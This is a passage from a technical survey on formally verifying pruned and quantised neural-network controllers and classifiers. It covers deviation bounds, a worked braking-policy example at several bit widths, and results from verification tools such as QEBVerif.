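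$$\tau = \sum_{k} \Big(\prod_{j>k} \|W'_j\|\Big)\, \|\Delta W_k\|\, H_{k-1}.$$

$W'_j$ is a pruned weight matrix, $\Delta W_k$ contains the weights deleted from layer $k$, and $H_{k-1}$ is a proven upper bound on the absolute values of the inputs to layer $k$ in the original network. The norm of a matrix is its largest row sum of absolute values.

The formula handles several pruned layers correctly, unlike Shamrai's sum. It uses the original network's values up to the pruned layer and the pruned matrices after it, so it counts every change exactly once. It is also tighter in some cases because it uses proved limits on the neurons' values. In the braking policy, both hidden neurons output at most 1. For rounding the weight 0.1 to 0.08, the formula gives $0.02 \times 1 = 0.02$, which equals the true deviation and is below the margin of 0.03, while Shamrai's bound of 0.040 is above it. For deleting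 the weight −1 on the distance, the formula gives 1.1, although the true deviation is 0.02, because it still multiplies by the whole output layer and does not use the fact that the distance is never more than 0.2.

For a classifier, the results on the pruned network bound the original's certified accuracy. Suppose the verifier checks 100 images and finds that the pruned network's margin is above $2\tau$ on 60 of them, so the original is robust on those, and at or below $-2\tau$ on another 25, so the original isn't robust on those. The original's certified accuracy is therefore between 60% and 75%, and the verifier needs to check the original on only the other 15 images.

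Heavier pruning can make the small network easier to verify, but it usually increases $\tau$, so fewer results carry over. Li and colleagues note that $\tau$ stays small if the deleted weights in each row add up to little, and that pruning later layers tends to increase $\tau$ less because fewer matrices follow. An engineer who prunes for this purpose should limit the total deleted from each row instead of only considering the size of each weight.

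### Pruning only to make verification easier

Earlier work pruned networks to make them easier to verify, but did not prove how the pruned networks related to the originals. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on images of digits and clothes, pruned and retrained them, and ran three verification tools on them. Without pruning, complete verifiers mostly failed to finish within ten minutes, even on networks with about 50,000 connections and 896 neurons. That count must include the 784 input pixels, which leaves about a hundred neurons in the other layers.

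Removing neurons helped every tool, and some combinations of tool and settings could check all the pruned networks in time. To choose the neurons, Guidotti and colleagues added a penalty during training that pushed the neurons' scaling factors towards zero, then deleted the neurons with the smallest factors. Removing individual weights helped only in small networks and at high sparsity, such as 90%. This is probably because a neuron with fewer connections can still switch on and off, so the verifier may still have to consider both cases.

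These proofs apply to the pruned and retrained network, so it is the one to deploy. This may be the simplest approach for a controller that has to be small anyway, because there is no need to transfer a proof from the original if the pruned controller has its own proof and performs well enough.

If the original network is deployed, a safety proof for the pruned network alone does not show that the original is safe. For example, a policy might brake when $y = 0.1 - 0.2\,\text{ReLU}(v)$ is above 0. Removing the ReLU neuron leaves $y = 0.1$, so the pruned policy always brakes, but at $v = 1$ the original outputs −0.1 and does not brake.

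Counterexamples are more useful, because each can be tested by running the original network once. Deleting the weight 0.1 from the first section's braking policy produces a counterexample at $v = 0$, $d = 0.2$, but the original brakes in that state, so the counterexample is spurious. If the original had failed there too, verifying the pruned network alone would have exposed a real fault in the original.

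## Networks rounded to fewer bits

Quantisation is the other common way to shrink a controller. It stores the weights, and usually the neurons' values too, as integers with few bits. An 8-bit weight takes a quarter of the memory of a 32-bit one, and integer arithmetic uses less energy. *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) mentions a Tesla driving chip that stores all of a network's weights and data as 8-bit integers. Rounding changes each weight only slightly but can still break a verified property, and adding bits doesn't always help.

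### Rounding errors in two layers

In fixed-point arithmetic, the integer $n$ stands for the number $n/2^F$, where $F$ is the number of fractional bits. Neighbouring numbers are $2^{-F}$ apart, a distance called the step. To quantise a number $x$, a program computes

$$\hat x = \text{clamp}\big(\text{round}(2^F x),\ \text{lowest},\ \text{highest}\big),$$

where the clamp replaces anything outside the available range with the nearest end of it. Signed numbers with 8 bits, 6 of them fractional, run from −2 to about 1.98 in steps of about 0.016.

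In each layer, the device multiplies integer weights by integer inputs, adds up the products and rounds the sum back to the chosen number of fractional bits. It also clamps the result between zero, which implements the ReLU, and the highest value that fits in the available bits. Rounding the weights makes them slightly inaccurate before the network runs, and every evaluation adds new rounding errors in the neurons.

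Zhang, Song and Sun use a network with two hidden neurons as an example. Its inputs are integers from 0 to 15, which the original network divides by 15. For the inputs 9 and 6, one hidden neuron is off and the other gives

$$h = 1.2 \times 0.6 - 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.64, \qquad y = 0.3\,h = 0.192.$$

The quantised version divides the inputs by 16 and keeps two fractional bits for weights and hidden values, which rounds them to the nearest multiple of 0.25. The weights 1.2, −0.2 and 0.3 become 1.25, −0.25 and 0.25. The hidden sum is $1.25 \times 0.5625 - 0.25 \times 0.375 \approx 0.61$, which rounds to 0.5. The output, which isn't rounded, is $0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.125$.

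The output is too low by 0.067, about a third of its correct value. The error in the hidden value contributes $0.3 \times 0.14 = 0.042$ of this, and rounding the output weight contributes the other $0.05 \times 0.5 = 0.025$.

### The braking policy at five precisions

The braking policy from the first section shows what such errors do to a safety property. It brakes if $y = \text{ReLU}(v) + 0.1\,\text{ReLU}(1-d) - 0.05$ is above 0, and it must always brake for distances up to 0.2. Suppose the device rounds to the nearest step and the sensor readings are already multiples of the step. The worst state is then $v = 0$ with the largest permitted distance:

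| Fractional bits | 0.1 becomes | −0.05 becomes | Output in the worst state | Brakes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 | yes |
| 4 | 0.125 | −0.0625 | 0.0625 | yes |
| 5 | 0.09375 | −0.0625 | 0 | no |
| 6 | 0.09375 | −0.046875 | 0.03125 | yes |

With two bits, the weight of 0.1 is less than half a step, so it rounds to zero and the policy fails exactly as it did after magnitude pruning. With three and four bits, the property holds only because the rounding errors happen to push the output upwards.

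A conventional verifier would miss only the failure at five bits. With the rounded weights and real-number arithmetic, the output is at least $0.09375 \times 0.8 - 0.0625 = 0.0125$, so the verifier correctly proves that the network always brakes under that arithmetic. On the device, the largest permitted distance is 0.1875. The product $0.09375 \times 0.8125 \approx 0.076$ rounds down to 0.0625, the bias cancels it, and the vehicle doesn't brake.

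By the margin rule, the safety property survives rounding to six or more bits. Rounding the weight, the bias or the sum moves the output by at most half a step, so rounding all three moves it by at most 1.5 steps. At six bits, 1.5 steps is 0.023, which is less than the margin of 0.03, and the steps get smaller with more bits.

### Robustness that comes and goes

Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020) showed in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* that a classifier's robustness can be lost and regained as bits are added. Rounding a single number can cause this. For example, 5/16 rounds to 1/2 with one fractional bit, 1/4 with two and 3/8 with three, so a decision that depends on whether the value exceeds 0.3 changes twice.

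Giacobbe and colleagues also built the first complete verifier for networks with several bits per number. It translates the integer program, bit by bit, into a logical formula that has a solution only if there is a counterexample, and passes the formula to a general-purpose solver. The main difficulty is that a neuron's sum can have hundreds of terms. Hardware adds them one after another, and a direct translation produces an equally long chain. The verifier instead splits each sum in half repeatedly, so that 784 products form a tree ten additions deep. This gives the same result because a sum of $k$ products of $B$-bit numbers is given $2B + \log_2 k$ bits, which is enough to rule out overflow.

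They tested this on a classifier of handwritten digits with 106 neurons, not counting the input pixels. At 6 bits, the median time per image was 3 hours 25 minutes with the chain and 18 minutes with the tree. At 7 bits and above, the chain always exceeded the 16-hour limit, while the tree took 1 hour 29 minutes at 7 bits and almost 9 hours at 10.

They then compared the exact results with those of a verifier that analysed the original network over real numbers. An image counts as robust if changing each pixel by one or two grey levels can't produce a wrong answer. For the 244 images that every method could decide, the results in percent were:

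| Bits | Correct | Robust | Real-number verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73.4 | 69.7 | 28.3 |
| 7 | 91.8 | 86.5 | 8.2 |
| 8 | 92.2 | 88.9 | 3.3 |
| 9 | 94.3 | 91.4 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 95.5 | 91.4 | 0.8 |

Most of the wrong verdicts at 6 bits were false assurances. An ordinary accuracy test would have exposed most of these, because the 6-bit network misclassified 26.6% of the images without any attack. The 0.8% at 9 and 10 bits is harder to detect. Average robustness never fell as bits were added, so the reversals concern individual images, some of which were robust at 7 bits but open to attack at 9 and 10.

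A second experiment is closer to the case of a controller that loses its safety while still earning a similar reward. A network predicted students' maths scores, and the verifier computed a limit on how much the prediction could change if only the student's gender changed. This limit rose from 15 points at 10 bits to 22 points at 6 bits, while the average prediction error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 points.

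*Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) later found the same reversals in two sets of small classifiers. The verdicts on some of their safety properties flipped erratically as the number of bits changed, and the paper suggests that these properties were close to failing anyway. This fits the braking policy, where the reversals stop once the possible rounding error is smaller than the margin.

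### Bounding the error with QEBVerif

QEBVerif proves a limit on how much the quantised version of a network can differ from the original. It starts by tracking differences as ReluDiff does, but adds up to half a step of rounding error at each hidden neuron. It must also account for the upper clamp, which raises the number of cases per neuron from nine to eighteen.

For the small network above, Zhang, Song and Sun consider all inputs within 3 of (9, 6). The proved range for the error is −0.245 to 0.118. Running both networks on all 49 of these inputs gives a true range of −0.152 to 0.002. The bound is valid but overstates the largest error by about 60%.

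If the bound is too loose for a proof, QEBVerif describes both networks exactly with linear constraints, some on integer variables, and passes them to an optimisation solver, which makes the method complete. In 2,700 tests on aircraft collision avoidance and digit networks, tracking alone proved 60.2% of the error limits. With the solver, QEBVerif settled 85.7% within an hour each, and adding the tracked differences as constraints raised this to 88.6%.

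The precision and the size of the region both matter a great deal. For one ACAS Xu network, the more accurate of QEBVerif's two tracking methods proved this many of 25 error limits, with the radius measured in steps of the 8-bit inputs:

| Bits | Radius 3 | Radius 6 | Radius 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| 8 | 24 | 18 | 8 |
| 10 | 25 | 22 | 9 |

Some of the unproved limits may be false. But at 4 bits the method also fails to prove some true ones, since just subtracting the two networks' output ranges proved 15 of the 25 limits at the smallest radius. Each rounding at 4 bits can be off by 0.125, and the errors the method tracks build up from layer to layer, whereas the clamp keeps the quantised network's own hidden values below 4.

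For a controller with a single output, such as a force, QEBVerif's limit on the output deviation can be used directly in the margin rule and the deviation budget. The limit isn't enough for a controller that compares scores, because QEBVerif checks only the score of the action that the original network chooses. Teuber and colleagues note that QEBVerif doesn't apply directly to networks that aren't quantised. But its formula for the weight changes doesn't require them to be small, so it could probably compare an original network with a version that is both pruned and rounded.

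### Training with the rounding included

*Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2022) adapts certified training to integer networks. For each training image, the program computes lower and upper bounds on every neuron, using the same rounding and clamping as the device. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so the rounded bounds are still valid. The loss penalises any wrong class whose upper bound reaches the right class's lower bound.

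Rounding turns the output into a step function, whose slope is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent would normally have no effect. The program therefore rounds when it calculates the bounds but treats rounding as having a slope of 1 when it calculates the gradient.

Their verifier uses the same bounds. If the bounds don't prove an image robust, the verifier searches for an attack. If it finds none, it splits the region and tries again. With real numbers this could go on forever, but an integer network has finitely many inputs, so in the worst case the verifier splits until each piece contains a single input, for which the bounds are exact. Unlike the earlier solvers, it can run entirely on graphics processors.

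The comparison is with Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, who had made the bit-level approach up to a thousand times faster. The figures are percentages of test images:

| Images and method | Correct | Certified, 1 grey level | Certified, 4 grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, earlier method | 97.1 | 99 | 53 |
| Digits, interval training | 99.2 | 98.8 | 95.6 |
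| Clothes, earlier method | 85.6 | 76 | 36 |
| Clothes, interval training | 86.3 | 80.0 | 59.8 |

The earlier method's 99% is higher than its accuracy because it was measured on only part of the test set. Most of the improvement comes from the training, not the verifier. At 4 grey levels, the verifier left 3.51% of the digit images undecided without splitting and 3.47% with it.

On CIFAR-10, the training failed. One setting gave 83.1% accuracy but no certified images, and another gave 28.4% certified at 1 grey level but only 30.0% accuracy. Lechner and colleagues traced this to the clamp. The bounds are wider than the values that occur, so they reach the ends of the integer range, where the gradient is zero. A controller trained this way could have the same problem if its safety property covers a wide region. Choosing the integer range to fit the bounds instead of the usual values might help.

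### Are integer networks harder to verify?

*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) shows that verifying an already quantised network is NP-complete, because a counterexample is a short list of integers that a single run of the network can confirm. Verifying a real-valued network is also NP-complete. Henzinger and colleagues had proved that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard, which computer scientists believe is harder, but that result applies only if the property refers to individual bits and the number of bits is an input to the problem, written as an ordinary number. Eight digits can then specify a width of ten million bits, which no controller uses.

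Exact integer verification can still take much longer in practice. A real-valued ReLU has two straight pieces, so a verifier can split it into two cases and use fast linear methods in each. An 8-bit ReLU is a step function with up to 256 levels, and Henzinger and colleagues point out that linear methods become extremely inefficient on it.

A controller with few inputs can be verified more simply, by running the network on every possible input. With 8 bits per input, a policy with two inputs has 65,536 combinations. Four inputs give about 4.3 billion, which take 72 minutes to test at a million evaluations per second. Five inputs, as in ACAS Xu, take almost 13 days at that rate on one machine, but the work is easy to divide among several. If the test runs the same integer program as the device, it proves the open-loop property with all rounding and clamping included.

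### Quantised controllers in closed loop

In an early version of their paper, Giacobbe and colleagues also compared different precisions of a controller that balances an inverted pendulum, but they left this comparison out of the 2020 version. *Lyapunov-Guided Training for Hardware-Safe Neural Networks Under Fixed-Point Arithmetic* (2026) addresses networks that feed their hidden state back from step to step, which can drift until a number overflows. The method prevents this by projecting the hidden state back into a safe set. Preventing overflow does not ensure that the controller acts safely, for example that it steers a vehicle clear of obstacles.

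COOL-MC and Bak and Tran's backward search work unchanged on integer controllers, because they only have to run the network and can run the integer program itself. For the other closed-loop methods, QEBVerif's limit can serve as the deviation $D$ that the closed loop has to tolerate. As long as no value reaches the upper clamp, the worst possible deviation shrinks roughly in proportion to the rounding step, so each extra bit about halves it. If the closed loop tolerates some nonzero deviation, enough bits will therefore bring the worst case within that tolerance.

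### Rounding compared with pruning

Pruning has no comparable setting. Rounding moves a weight by at most half a step, whereas deleting a weight moves it by its full size. With 6 fractional bits, half a step is about 0.008, and deleting a weight of 0.5 moves it 64 times as far. The limit on rounding changes also helps in training. *Compression Aware Certified Training* (Xu and Singh, 2025) prepares CACTUS networks for quantisation by training them against the worst weight changes up to a fixed size.

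But rounding changes nearly every weight, while pruning changes only some. In a neuron with 50 inputs between 0 and 1, rounding the weights to 6 fractional bits can move the sum by up to 0.39 if all the errors point the same way, while deleting one weight of 0.1 moves it by at most 0.1. If pruning removes only weights smaller than half a rounding step, it sets to zero only weights that rounding would also have set to zero. A pruned network is also still a ReLU network, so every verifier for such networks still applies to it.

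An engineer who wants to both prune and round a policy should measure the margin again after pruning. Deleting the −1 weight on the distance from the braking policy changes the output by up to 0.02, which leaves 0.01 of the original margin for rounding. Rounding can change the output by up to 1.5 steps, so the policy would need 8 fractional bits to stay within that 0.01. But the pruned policy's measured margin is 0.05, so 5 bits are enough, even though the unpruned policy fails to brake at 5 bits.
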